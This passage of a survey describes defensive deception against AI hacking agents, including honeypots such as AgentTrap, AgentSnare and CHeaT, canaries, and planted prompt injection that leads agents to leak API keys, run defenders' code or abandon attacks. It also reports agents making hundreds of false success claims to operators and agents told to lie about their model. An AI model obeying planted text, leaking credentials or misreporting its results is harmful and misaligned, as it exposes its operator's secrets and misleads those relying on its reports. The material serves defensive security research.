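In another demonstration, the agent leaked secrets without opening a reverse shell. Text on the page led it to send the server its environment variables, which are settings that programs on a machine can read. These included an API key, a secret code that gives software access to an online service, with usage often billed to the key's owner. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that one hostile server could collect such keys from many security teams.

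### Requests that look like part of the job

An attacker may be able to obtain secrets without any command. *Counteroffensive AI*, a talk abstract from the TROOPERS security conference, describes fake login services built for this purpose. The speakers plant references to these services where an agent is likely to look, such as support tickets, forum posts and user profiles. The agent finds a reference and tests the service with the credentials its operator gave it. The service replies with plausible errors, such as an expired password notice, that encourage the agent to try other credentials.

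Banning agents from using outside login services would not solve this problem, because many companies let users sign in through an outside provider, and an agent must follow that link to test what lies behind the login. The agent may have no reliable way to tell a genuine provider from one that a stranger mentioned in a forum. Planting such a reference requires only an account that can post text on the target. The abstract gives no success rates. It advises companies to give agents accounts that exist only for the test and to change the passwords immediately afterwards.

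Wang and colleagues tested a related method in October 2026 with AgentTrap, a three-stage honeypot that requests an API key from the agent as if the key were part of an exploit.

1. The defender adds "sentinel endpoints" to a web application. These are addresses that no normal user would visit but that an agent is likely to discover when it explores the site.
2. When an agent contacts one, a language model on the defender's side writes the replies. It takes into account the agent's current request, its earlier requests and the actual state of the application. Each reply therefore fits with what the agent has already seen, and real details from the application make the fake material more convincing.
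3. AgentTrap starts with weak hints of a vulnerability. If the agent keeps probing, refines its inputs and makes more targeted requests, the hints become stronger. Only when the agent's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing the false lead does AgentTrap claim that it needs an API key to gain privileged access.

As in Mantis, the delay helps to confirm that an attack is under way and lets the agent commit itself to the false lead.

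To test the design, Wang and colleagues put the honeypot at a separate address from the real SQL injection flaw and repeated their 48 runs with eight agents under each of three defences. Static deception always returned the same fake reply. Fixed escalation varied its replies but always asked for the key after three interactions, regardless of how the agent had behaved.

| Defence | Runs that reached the real flag | Runs that gave up an API key |
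|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 (95.8%) | Not applicable |
| Static deception | 44 of 48 (91.7%) | 0 of 48 |
| Fixed escalation | 43 of 48 (89.6%) | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 9 of 48 (18.8%) |

All nine keys came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent. This PentestAgent is an open-source tool, not the system of the same name by Shen and colleagues. Most of the drop in successful attacks also came from these two agents, whose combined successes fell from 11 of 12 runs to five. AgentTrap made little or no difference to attacks by the other six agents, whose successes went from 35 of 36 runs to 33.

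The results also depended on the model. Both of these agents ran on two versions of DeepSeek-V4, the smaller Flash and the larger Pro. They gave up a key in all six Flash runs and never reached the flag. In the six Pro runs, they gave up a key three times but reached the flag five times, so in at least two runs the agent both gave up a key and completed its attack. A defender who captures a key therefore learns something about the attacker but may not have protected the target.

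CAI's prompt includes an explicit instruction to check the target's replies for malicious content, but this did not prevent the disclosures. The agent found the key on its own machine and submitted it as one more value to try. An agent looking for suspicious commands may see nothing wrong with a missing value in an exploit, especially after spending several steps on that exploit.

AgentTrap is designed to lead the agent to a particular action rather than keep it busy for as long as possible, so it did not consistently make attackers use the most tokens or time. Static deception was a simpler way to increase both.

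### Why some agents kept their keys

Wang and colleagues found that the attack failed against AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT because the models recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. The researchers credit the models rather than the harnesses because they found no protection in these agents that would have blocked the disclosure.

Strix kept its key because it runs its attack tools in a sandbox that cannot reach the process holding the key. Even if the model had obeyed the request, it would have had no key to send. In 2024, Heckel had similarly put the agent's control software and its attack tools on opposite ends of an SSH connection, and expected real attackers to do the same.

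A model that recognises one deceptive request may miss a better-worded one. A sandbox protects the key however the request is worded, but the agent can still waste its budget on the false lead or give away anything its operator has put inside the sandbox, such as a test account's password.

The experiment cannot show exactly how much the model and the harness each contributed. The three agents whose models refused ran only on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, whereas CAI and PentestAgent ran only on DeepSeek models. Running CAI on a Claude model would help separate the two effects. The model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pentest-ai and PentAGI used the same two DeepSeek models and never revealed a key. Wang and colleagues do not explain why these two agents behaved differently.

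### The objection to striking back

Mantis's active mode lets the defender run commands on someone else's machine. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* says such "hack-back" operations raise legal and ethical concerns that limit where they could be used, although it does not analyse any particular country's law. The method was tested only in isolated environments. *Say Shibboleth* describes a later system, BlackSea, that also runs code on the attacker's machine, using booby-trapped files planted on a honeypot to gather intelligence.

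Mantis acts only after someone has exploited a decoy, which is good evidence of an attack but doesn't establish who is responsible or who owns the machine used. A tester with the owner's permission would exploit the decoy too, as would the agent of a contractor who hadn't been told about it. The machine Mantis strikes might also belong to an innocent third party if the attacker had broken into it earlier.

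The Mantis paper's answer is the passive mode, a tarpit that keeps the agent busy on the defender's own system and runs nothing on the attacker's machine. It also works against an agent in a secure sandbox, where a reverse shell would give the defender little of value. The tests suggest that a defender would lose little by choosing the tarpit, which was only slightly less reliable than the counterattack.

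Heckel suggests other measures that don't require the agent to download anything. A defender could use unusual tokens that make some models produce endless gibberish, or text that breaks the format the harness expects. Developers could also train models to stop when they encounter a particular safety phrase. Heckel expects policymakers to find these measures more attractive because they weaken an attack without placing code on the attacker's system.

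AgentTrap's request for a key is harder to classify. The defender runs no code on the attacker's machine, and the agent itself sends the key, but the defender ends up with a working credential that may belong to a legitimate tester or to someone the attacker stole it from. Recording the key or reporting it to the company that issued it would be easier to justify than using it to access the account.

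## Fixed decoys and misleading text

Defenders can prepare deceptive material, such as fake logs, false version numbers and folders that lead nowhere, before an attack and leave it unchanged whatever the agent does. Most of this material contains no instructions to the model and has an effect only if the agent believes it or spends time on it.

### CHeaT's cloaks, honey and traps

The CHeaT tool by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues plants decoys and misleading text automatically. In their threat model, the defender adds text before the attack in places an agent is likely to read, such as log files, file names, service banners and web-page comments. The text must not break the system or confuse its legitimate users. The defender does not know which model or prompt the attacker uses, and no person helps the agent if it gets stuck.

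Cloaks hide valuable assets from the agent, honey exposes the agent's presence, and traps slow it down or stop it. According to Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 14 of the 15 techniques exploit an agent's tendency to trust text it has not verified. The exception is the command with a huge output, which relies only on the model's limited memory. The table lists the other weaknesses each technique exploits.

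| Group | What the defender plants | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloak | A false record that all known flaws have been fixed | Training bias |
| Cloak | Special characters that hide a version number or garble a file name | Tokenisation |
| Cloak | A false version number | None |
| Cloak | A trail of tempting clues that leads away from valuable systems | Training bias, following one lead to its end |
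| Honey | A link or login that a skilled person would recognise as a trap | Training bias, following one lead to its end |
| Honey | A password that a model and a person copy differently | Tokenisation |
| Trap | A long list of flaws that do not exist | Limited memory |
| Trap | Bait for a command with a huge output | Limited memory |
| Trap | Files that refer to one another in a circle | Training bias, following one lead to its end |
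| Trap | Rare tokens that make some models produce gibberish | Tokenisation, hallucination |
| Trap | Text that triggers a model's safety training | Safety training |
| Trap | An injected instruction that changes the agent's goal | None |
| Trap | A supposed fix that runs the defender's code on the attacker's machine | Training bias |
| Trap | A script on the target that raises an alarm when the agent runs it | Training bias |
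| Trap | A costly and futile task, such as guessing passwords | Training bias |

Training bias here means a preference for whatever appears often in a model's training data, such as famous vulnerabilities or accounts called "admin". The tokenisation techniques use characters that look normal or are invisible on a screen but change the model's input. If a decoy password contains them, the version later entered at the login reveals whether a person or a model copied it.

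To test PentestGPT for the habit of following one lead to its end, the researchers gave it a file server with many ordinary folders and one tempting folder that contained 250 more, each inside the last. Across 20 trials, the agent consistently went to the bottom. When clues led in a circle, GPT-4o noticed that it was revisiting the same files but went back to "double check" them. It began to invent hidden files after three cycles and hidden credentials after eight.

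A larger context window did not solve the distraction problem. PentestGPT keeps a written list of possible tasks. The researchers put one obviously valuable task on the list, a login with verified credentials, then added irrelevant tasks and recorded which one the agent chose. Its accuracy fell from 100% to about 20% once the list reached roughly 60 tasks, or 10,000 tokens. All four models had context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, so the right task was still in context when they chose another.

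### The eleven protected machines

To compare techniques, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote 249 pieces of deceptive text and put each in 17 kinds of location. They tested them on three agents (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal), running each agent with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The text succeeded 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. Phrasing it as an explicit prompt injection usually lowered the rate, because the models or their providers' filters detected the manipulation.

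These percentages overstate how often the text changed an attack. The researchers counted most false information as successful once it entered the agent's summary of what it knew, whether or not the agent acted on it.

The test on complete attacks is more informative. The team ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o on 11 practice machines, three times without a defence and three times with ten planted items drawn from the most effective combinations of technique and location. Each attack had two stages, gaining access to the machine and then gaining full control of it. With the defence in place, the agent never got past the first stage on any machine, so the paper claims 100% protection.

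Without a defence, however, the agent completed both stages at least once on only five of the 11 machines, and neither stage on three. CHeaT can't be credited with protecting machines the agent couldn't break into anyway. The stronger evidence is that the agent identified a way in during 19 of the 33 undefended runs and none of the 33 defended ones. The difference is large, but it comes from one agent with one 2024 model.

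### Attackers who know about the traps

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also gave PentestGPT several ways to recognise CHeaT's material. They tested each on a mix of harmless and deceptive items, using GPT-4o.

| Countermeasure | Deceptive items that still worked | Harmless items wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | Not applicable |
| Relevant excerpts from the CHeaT paper | 78.1% | 8.8% |
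| Similar examples of deceptive text | 74.0% | 8.1% |
| Simple text classifier | 70.4% | 5.8% |
| Neural text classifier | 5.0% | 66.1% |
| Prompt that describes the techniques | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Prompt optimised to resist manipulation | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples | 10.7% | 49.2% |
| Majority vote of the detectors | 14.2% | 25.1% |

The countermeasures that stopped most of the deception also made the agent distrust 94% of harmless items, leaving it with little of the real information it needed.

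The majority vote offers the best balance, but the researchers argue that it would still fail against many traps. If each of ten traps works 14.2% of the time, the calculation used for pass@3 gives a 78% chance that at least one works. This assumes that the traps are independent, which is doubtful because an agent that recognises one may become suspicious of the rest.

The results for GPT-4o also don't apply equally to other models, since some 2024 models could use a warning much better than others. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received excerpts from the paper, only 48.7% of the deceptive items fooled it, and it wrongly rejected just 7.7% of the harmless ones. However, the test items were reworded versions of the examples available to the countermeasures, so unfamiliar traps might have been harder to spot.

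### The 2026 retest

In the AgentSnare paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether fixed deception still works on newer models. They adapted 13 of CHeaT's 15 techniques, covering all six tactics, and placed the material mainly in web-page comments and other text that an agent's tools return.

Interference@20 is the share of 20 interaction steps in which the deceptive material affects the agent's behaviour. Across six models and six tactics, the average was below 0.2, or fewer than four steps out of 20.

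Interference@20 measures how long a deception influences the agent, not how much it damages the attack, so the success rate matters more. A deception with a low score can still work. For example, one false refusal on a login page might affect a single decision and still make the agent miss the only real flaw.

Wang and colleagues therefore planted all 13 artefacts together in 15 CVE-Bench applications and ran four models against them. At pass@3, the agents succeeded in 29 of the 60 model-application pairs, the same number as with no defence, and the count for each model was also unchanged. The researchers could not attribute any agent action to eight of the artefacts. The other five each used up only one or two of the agent's actions, a negligible delay in a budget of 200 calls.

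The agents' trajectories suggested three reasons for the failure:

- **Mismatch with the agent's hypothesis (six artefacts).** The agents ignored claims about unrelated vulnerabilities, private resources and injected instructions because these had nothing to do with the flaw they were investigating.
- **Cheap falsification (five artefacts).** The agents followed a clue briefly and found that it was false. One artefact claimed that a certain user had a weak password. The agent looked at the system's list of users, found no such person and moved on.
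- **Stronger evidence from the real target (two artefacts).** The agents saw through text that special characters had distorted and carried on with an attack they had already verified. In one case, the agent recovered the version number that the characters were supposed to hide.

### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-4o kept returning to a circle of files, while the agents in the retest dropped a false clue after one or two checks. Better models may explain this difference, but the retest cannot show how much they contributed because it also changed the tasks, the harness and the deceptive material.

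Both teams used PentestGPT, but Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested an older version that stored every lead in its task list without judging whether it was genuine, so false information had a lasting influence. CHeaT's agent also had to take over whole machines, with many files and services to explore, while the retest's agents attacked individual web applications.

The retest may also have used weaker material. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues chose items from combinations that had already performed well, whereas Wang and colleagues used one version of each technique and left out circular references and rare tokens. Leaving out circular references matters because Zhan and colleagues found that newer models still entered loops of fake references in most runs, although that experiment involved academic citations.

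Pass@3 can also hide a partial effect. If a defence cut an agent's success rate per attempt from 90% to 60%, its pass@3 rate would fall only from 99.9% to 93.6%. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3 also had low success rates to begin with, so most of the evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3.

Each team also had a reason to prefer its own result. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues were presenting their own system, CHeaT. Wang and colleagues were presenting a rival system, AgentSnare, whose main justification is that fixed decoys fail.

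The retest is still the better guide to how a web application would fare against a strong 2026 agent, because it used such agents and checked whether they broke in. Scattering generic false claims through such an application probably achieves little. Other researchers could make a direct comparison by running current models against the 11 original machines, which Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) list among their released materials in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*.

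### Canaries

A canary is a decoy, such as a honeytoken, that serves as an alarm. It can work even if the agent realises its mistake a moment later. Five of the retest's artefacts looked useless because they wasted only one or two actions, but that could be enough to trigger a canary.

Tracebit, which sells canaries, tested them on ten models in a controlled environment on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports that over 951 runs, agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a canary warned the defender first. The median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

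Tracebit has a strong interest in this result. It described AI attackers as an "existential threat" to a business like its own, and it tested its own type of product in its own environment. It also acknowledged that an agent can process enough data to spot poorly maintained canaries, such as a password that nobody has used for six months.

An alarm does not stop the attack. Cox (2026), Tracebit's co-founder, called eight minutes an uncomfortably short time to notice an intruder, understand the attack and contain it. In a later Tracebit experiment with ordinary canaries in place, agents still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs.

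### Canaries that also disrupt the attack

Tracebit then tried to make canaries interrupt the agent as well as report it. One version contains a short string that triggers the model's safety training, as one of CHeaT's traps does. According to Tracebit's *Context bombs*, this cut the rate of complete cloud account takeovers from 36% to 1%, across 152 runs and five models. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 93% to zero.

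In the AgentSnare retest, by contrast, a notice prohibiting penetration testing did not stop the attacks. The wording and location of the text may matter a great deal. The method also works only on agents with such safeguards, as Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense*. He expects more attackers to run models without these safeguards on their own machines.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that fixed deception can still mislead current models. The company tested nine techniques on seven models in 773 runs. Each agent started with limited access to an AWS account and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges.

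The most effective technique the company describes is a fake penetration-test report that labels the real targets as canaries. In tests on GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, the report alone reduced the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to two. Some agents treated the warning as genuine and stopped early without touching systems they could have exploited.

The reasons for failure in the retest may explain why this report succeeded. Which resources were safe to touch mattered to the agent, and checking the report's claim about them was risky because using a real canary would raise an alarm. The account contained canaries, which made the claim more plausible, so the same report might be less convincing in a system without them.

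Other techniques only delayed the attack. GLM-5.3 took an average of 31.2 minutes to reach its first objective when it had to crack several layers of encryption, compared with 4.0 minutes without them, but it succeeded in all ten runs either way.

When Tracebit used all nine techniques together, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 70 of 71 at baseline. GPT-6 Astra achieved eight of those 13 successes, in ten runs. Tracebit is adding these techniques to its products, but says it finds more capable models harder to deceive. The combination slowed every model at the start. After five minutes, none of the 70 runs had reached an objective, compared with 41 of the 71 baseline runs.

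## Decoy systems that adapt to the agent

In the AgentSnare retest, the planted note about a weak password failed because the user it named was not on the system's user list. An adaptive decoy adds supporting evidence when the agent looks for it, so it would have added that user to the list. This is difficult because each new fake has to agree with all the earlier ones.

### Why separately written replies give a decoy away

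A language model can write a plausible reply to almost any command, which makes it an obvious choice for running a honeypot. Suppose an agent on a fake server opens a settings file that contains a database address, then opens the file again twenty commands later. If the model has no record of its first reply, it will probably invent a different address, and the agent can detect the fake from the contradiction alone. The false refusal on the Juice Shop login page avoids this problem because it adds no facts that later replies could contradict.

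*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) measured how convincing model-written web honeypots are. Five inexpensive models imitated 16 small web services. Each model received the service's specification and, with every request, the whole exchange so far. Four attacking agents each had a fixed goal, such as changing an administrator's password, and could leave if they thought they had found a honeypot. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the model-written honeypots, compared with 30.7 to simple rule-based ones. They recognised the model-written honeypots in only 24% of runs on average.

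When the agents did recognise a fake, they often cited replies that conflicted with earlier ones. Vero and colleagues also tested withholding the history from the honeypot's model whenever a second model judged that a request did not depend on it. The detection rate rose from 38% to 66% with one honeypot model and from 50% to 82% with another. The attacker in this test, Gemini CLI, also mistook many real services for honeypots, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves. Gemini CLI sent more requests to the versions with less history (110 instead of 83 with the first model), so contradictions can expose a decoy without reducing the number of requests an agent sends.

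Supplying the whole history also has drawbacks. The median reply took between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds, depending on the model, and agents repeatedly cited slow replies as evidence of a honeypot. Giving the honeypot a second task made it easier to detect. When Vero and colleagues told the models to convince attackers that the service was secure, the agents stayed for 101.9 requests on average but detected 45% of the fakes. When the researchers told the models to try prompt injection, detection rose to 50% and the average visit fell to 49.1 requests.

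### The parts of AgentSnare

AgentSnare stores the facts about its decoy outside the model. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues place a proxy, a program that forwards requests, in front of the real application. The proxy adds hints to the application's replies, such as page comments, extra headers and site map entries, that all point to a maintenance SSH login that requires no password. The fake files among these hints show the real server's version number and dates several weeks old. The agent can still reach the real flaw.

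An agent that uses the maintenance login enters ShadowOS, a simulated server. ShadowOS keeps a ledger of every fact it has established, including files, accounts, permissions and any changes the agent has made. It also keeps a graph of things the agent could investigate and the links between them, such as a password opening a particular database. A small language model, the constructor, proposes new material within the limits set by the graph, and a conventional program, the kernel, accepts or rejects it.

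The ledger covers only the decoy. Requests to the real application never reach ShadowOS, so the constructor has no record of what the agent has learned there. It has only a fixed profile to help it match the real server and application.

### One request for a configuration file

Suppose that the agent asks to read a configuration file that does not yet exist in the decoy. ShadowOS handles the request in five steps:

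1. It uses the graph to find what the request may reveal. A configuration file may contain settings and credentials, but not an unrelated way to gain more privileges.
2. It gives the constructor the input *x*ₜ = (*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *W*ₜ, *F*ₜ, *q*). Here *h*ₜ is the history inside the decoy, *a*ₜ the current command, *W*ₜ the ledger, *F*ₜ the set of permitted next discoveries and *q* the server profile.
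3. The constructor proposes a reply and a list of the facts needed to support it. The reply might show the address of an internal database and the name of a deployment account. The list would then contain the file, the database host and the credentials.
4. The kernel checks the proposal. The reply must suit the command, the facts must agree with the ledger and stay within the permitted set, and nothing may expose a real secret or break basic rules such as file permissions.
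5. If the proposal passes, the kernel adds the facts to the ledger, extends the graph and sends the reply. It fills in fixed details such as the current user itself, and takes the free text from the constructor. If the proposal fails, the agent sees an error that adds no new facts.

When the agent opens the file again, the kernel returns the contents from the ledger without using the model, so the database address stays the same. If the agent edits the file, the change persists. The database host is also part of the decoy's record now, so the agent can investigate it without leaving the decoy.

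### Training with simulated attackers

A reply can be consistent and still give the agent no reason to stay. To teach the constructor which replies keep an attacker interested, Wang and colleagues needed to compare different replies to the same command. Old attack logs don't allow this comparison because they record only how the attacker reacted to the reply it received.

The researchers therefore simulated attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash played both the attacker and a teacher that wrote decoys, with separate prompts and histories. For each attacker command, the teacher proposed three replies, and the kernel discarded any that failed its checks. The simulation sampled four possible next actions after each remaining reply. It kept the reply with the highest retention, the share of those actions that continued to explore the decoy. If replies tied, it preferred the one that led to more exploration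 of the new material, then the one that less often led the attacker to become suspicious, quit or return to the real target.

The chosen reply became part of the history, and the process continued for up to 100 rounds. The 503 simulated attacks produced 24,807 decisions, which Wang and colleagues used to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The training data contained no CVE-Bench tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not one of the attackers in the later tests.

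This method evaluates each reply only one action ahead, so a reply could score best because it tempts the agent immediately, even if it has no useful effect ten commands later. With only four sampled actions per reply, ties are also likely, so the tie-breaking rules may have considerably affected what the model learned.

### Delay, Divert and Defuse

A count of successful attacks does not reveal how a decoy influenced the agent, so Wang and colleagues introduced three other measures. Suppose that a run contains *T* tool calls, of which *D* go to the decoy. The agent enters the decoy on call τ and sends *D*₊ of its later calls there. It claims to have completed its task *P* times, and *P*₊ of those claims rest on evidence from the decoy. Then:

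Delay = *D* / *T*

Divert = *D*₊ / (*T* − τ)

Defuse = *P*₊ / *P*

For example, an agent with 100 calls might enter the decoy on call 20 and send it 48 of the remaining 80 calls. Delay is 49% because the call that entered the decoy also counts, making 49 of 100. Divert is 60%, or 48 of 80. If the agent claims success five times and bases four of those claims on evidence from the decoy, Defuse is 80%.

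Delay measures the share of the whole run that the agent spent in the decoy, while Divert measures how well the decoy kept the agent there after it entered. Defuse concerns what the agent reports to its operator. An agent can spend little time in a decoy and still take all its evidence from there.

### Results on 15 applications

Wang and colleagues compared AgentSnare with two other interactive honeypots, using the same 15 CVE-Bench applications and four attacking models as the retest. Cowrie, an open-source honeypot, imitates an SSH server with a prepared file system and scripted replies. HoneyLLMd tracks the stage of an attack and uses GPT-5.4-mini to write replies. All three used the same proxy and the same advertised login, so the comparison mainly covers what happened after an agent entered.

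| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Model-application pairs exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% (85 of 294) | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% (369 of 517) | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% (648 of 724) | 0 of 60 |

At pass@3, no model exploited a real flaw behind AgentSnare, and neither did Rouxii, an agent built to look for honeypots. Claude Opus 4.6 was the hardest test because it was the strongest attacker when no defence was in place. It still exploited nine applications behind Cowrie and seven behind HoneyLLMd. The zeros for GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3 are weaker evidence for AgentSnare, because these models rarely succeeded even without a defence.

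A model can rank low on one of the three measures and high on another. GPT-5.4 sent the smallest share of its calls to AgentSnare's decoy (37.7%) but based the largest share of its claims on decoy evidence (96.5%). GLM-5.3 sent 59.3% of its calls to the decoy and based 86.0% of its claims on decoy evidence.

Agents claimed success about four times per run behind AgentSnare, compared with 1.6 times behind Cowrie. CVE-Bench's grader confirmed no exploit in any AgentSnare run, so all 724 claims were wrong, including the 76 that were not based on decoy evidence. An operator relying on these claims would have believed the attacks were going well.

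It is less clear why the remaining half of the calls achieved nothing. The agents kept sending some of them to the real application throughout the run. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited seven applications when HoneyLLMd took up 34.1% of its calls, but none when AgentSnare took up 47.0%. Lost time alone may not explain that drop. An agent that believes it has succeeded also has less reason to pursue the real flaw, but the experiment did not test that explanation separately.

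### Which parts matter, and what they cost

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of AgentSnare to find out which ones mattered, and tested each version against MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. With no defence in place, this attacker exploited six of the 15 applications.

| Version | Applications exploited |
|---|---|
| Full AgentSnare | 0 of 15 |
| ShadowOS with the untrained 4-billion-parameter model | 3 of 15 |
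| ShadowOS with GPT-6 Luna, a larger general model | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna writing each reply without ShadowOS | 4 of 15 |

The fairest test of the ledger and kernel compares the two GPT-6 Luna versions. Without ShadowOS, Delay fell by 4.8 percentage points, Divert by 5.6 and Defuse by 3.1, and the attacker exploited three more applications. Wang and colleagues conclude that both training and ShadowOS are essential. The results suggest this, but a difference of three applications out of 15 could easily arise by chance. The version without ShadowOS kept the agent nearly as busy as the others did, so separately written replies failed in this test mainly because more real attacks succeeded.

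The small model makes the system cheap to run. It used about 8 GB of memory on one graphics card, and the median command took around 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attacks at once. A decoy session used about 134,000 tokens on average. At the listed prices, that would cost between $0.72 and $3.61 on a frontier model, and 32 simultaneous attacks would cost up to $485 an hour. AgentSnare avoids these fees, although its owner still has to pay for the graphics card and electricity.

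### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh and colleagues avoid most of the consistency problem by sending a detected attacker to a working copy of the application. The copy runs the same software as the original, so its ordinary replies are consistent without a separate ledger. The idea predates language-model attackers, and they cite similar designs from 2005 and 2014. Their contribution is using a language model to plan the decoys from the application's source code.

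Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents make the plan before any attack. One studies the application and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. The other designs fake pages, hints and credentials to suit the application. Automatic checks reject a plan if, for instance, a fake page would replace a real one. Planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application.

During an attack, a router classifies each client as normal, suspect or confirmed. A client becomes suspect if it sends input that resembles an attack or a burst of requests for missing pages. It becomes a confirmed attacker if it uses a planted credential, opens a decoy or attacks one of the predicted places. From then on, the router sends all of the client's new requests to the copy. The basic version makes no model calls on the defender's side during the attack.

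In an extended version, Claude Opus 4.8 can add new decoys to the copy after the system confirms an attacker. This version also has extra rules for confirming attackers and a filter that stops the real application from revealing a known secret.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Plan made in advance | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 exploited | 5 exploited | 1 exploited |
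| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 exploited | 0 exploited | 0 exploited |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 exploited | 0 exploited | 0 exploited |

The first zero in the "Plan made in advance" column comes from only 31 valid runs, and the second comes from the 20 new tasks, all of which had valid runs. The Opus tests are weaker evidence that the defence generalises, because the researchers developed the decoys on those tasks and against that attacker.

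Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the copy. When the plan was made in advance, ARTEX exploited the copy in 14 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker within five or six requests, or less than half a minute. The analyst agent had identified the vulnerable part of the code in only 22 of the 39 CVE-Bench plans. When it missed a flaw that ARTEX could exploit, the decoys or another predicted place exposed ARTEX first.

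ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of those it hadn't exploited anything. In one run it found that a leaked administrator password didn't work and called it a decoy, but still reported a secret key from the same file as real. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs.

The adaptive additions made no statistically significant difference. This result is weak evidence about adaptive decoys in general, because the model began making these additions only after the router had moved the attacker from the real application to the copy.

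This design depends on the router recognising the attacker before an exploit reaches the real application, whereas AgentSnare relies on the agent preferring the decoy. Roh and colleagues made recognition easier by giving each attacker its own connection to the router. In practice, an attacker could change its address or session and start again as a new client. If the router wrongly confirmed a legitimate user as an attacker, that user would stay on the copy. The router never confirmed a harmless crawler as an attacker in 117 runs, but the crawler only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload anything.

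The researchers did not test a system that simply blocked the same clients, so their results can't show that moving attackers to a copy works better than blocking them.

### When misleading an attacker may work better than blocking it

*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for misdirection. In its analysis, an attacker sends many prompts to an AI system and uses a second model, the judge, to pick out apparent successes, but can verify only a few of them. Blocking helps the attacker discard its failures because the judge easily recognises refusals, whereas a harmless reply that looks like a success uses up one of the attacker's checks.

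A simplified version of their formula shows the effect. Let *q* be the share of prompts that would produce a harmful reply, *m* the share of those replies that the defence misses, and *f* the share of harmless replies that the judge mistakes for successes. Assume that the judge accepts every real success and that the defence never intervenes against a harmless reply. With blocking, the probability that an apparent success is real is:

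η = *qm* / (*qm* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If the attacker verifies *K* apparent successes, it finds at least one real success with probability 1 − (1 − η)ᴷ.

Suppose that *q* is 10%, *m* is 5% and *f* is 1%. Out of 1,000 prompts, five produce real successes that get past the defence, and the judge wrongly accepts nine harmless replies. An apparent success is then real 36% of the time, and an attacker that checks five has an 89% chance of finding a real one. Now suppose that the defence replaces the 95 harmful replies it catches with misleading text instead of a refusal, and the judge accepts this text as a success 80% of the time. This adds 76 false successes, so only 5.6% of apparent successes are real, and the attacker's chance of finding a real one in five checks falls to 25%.

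Soosahabi and Namsani conclude that an attacker's success rate against blocking can approach 100% as the attacker sends more prompts, whereas misdirection can keep the rate below a limit. They tested misdirection on three automated jailbreak tools, which search for prompts that make a model break its safety rules. Misleading replies nearly eliminated verified successes, and some tools stopped early because they classified a misleading reply as a successful jailbreak.

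These were not penetration tests, and the model excludes attackers that can check every attempt easily and directly. A penetration-testing agent can often do this, for instance by trying a password. This objection is weaker if the check also takes place inside a decoy such as AgentSnare's, where a fake password can open a fake account. If the agent can check against the real application, the mathematical advantage of misdirection may disappear.

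### Identifying the model and harness

Some deception works only on certain agents, as AgentTrap's requests for keys did. A defender who knew which model and harness an attack used could choose a suitable decoy more reliably.

*Say Shibboleth* describes honeypot services that collect this information as a condition of access. One imitates a tool server that holds deployment keys. To open a session, the agent must name the model it runs on, supposedly because the protocol requires it. To get the keys, it must then write several short work records, such as a risk assessment. If the agent gives no believable name, a classifier compares the wording of those records with samples from known models.

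Other services identify the harness from what it does automatically. Some harnesses mask passwords in a tool's output before the model sees them, so a password that comes back masked reveals the harness. Another test delays a reply for 150 seconds and records when the harness stops waiting. The service can also check whether the harness sends several requests at once or one after another.

The tests covered 15 models. Stated names alone identified the right model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the service, while the writing alone did so in 36% to 54%. Accuracy was 90% to 92% on the two services that used both. The harness tests identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

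In a separate test with five models, the service that required the model's name as part of the protocol obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs. Prompt injection that openly asked for the name obtained it in none of 30 runs, and every agent that received the injection recognised it during the attack.

Attackers can instruct their agents to lie about which model they run on. When six models were given such instructions, the accuracy of the names they stated fell from 95% to 8%, but a classifier still identified the right model from the writing in 77% of runs. The classifier had been given samples from all six models, so it would be less reliable on a model outside that set.

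*Say Shibboleth* covers only identification and does not test decoys tailored to the result. Its classifier uses records from the whole attack, so a defender adapting a decoy during an attack would have to rely on less text or on the name the agent gave at the start, which a careful operator can fake.

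## Responses that hide or alter real evidence

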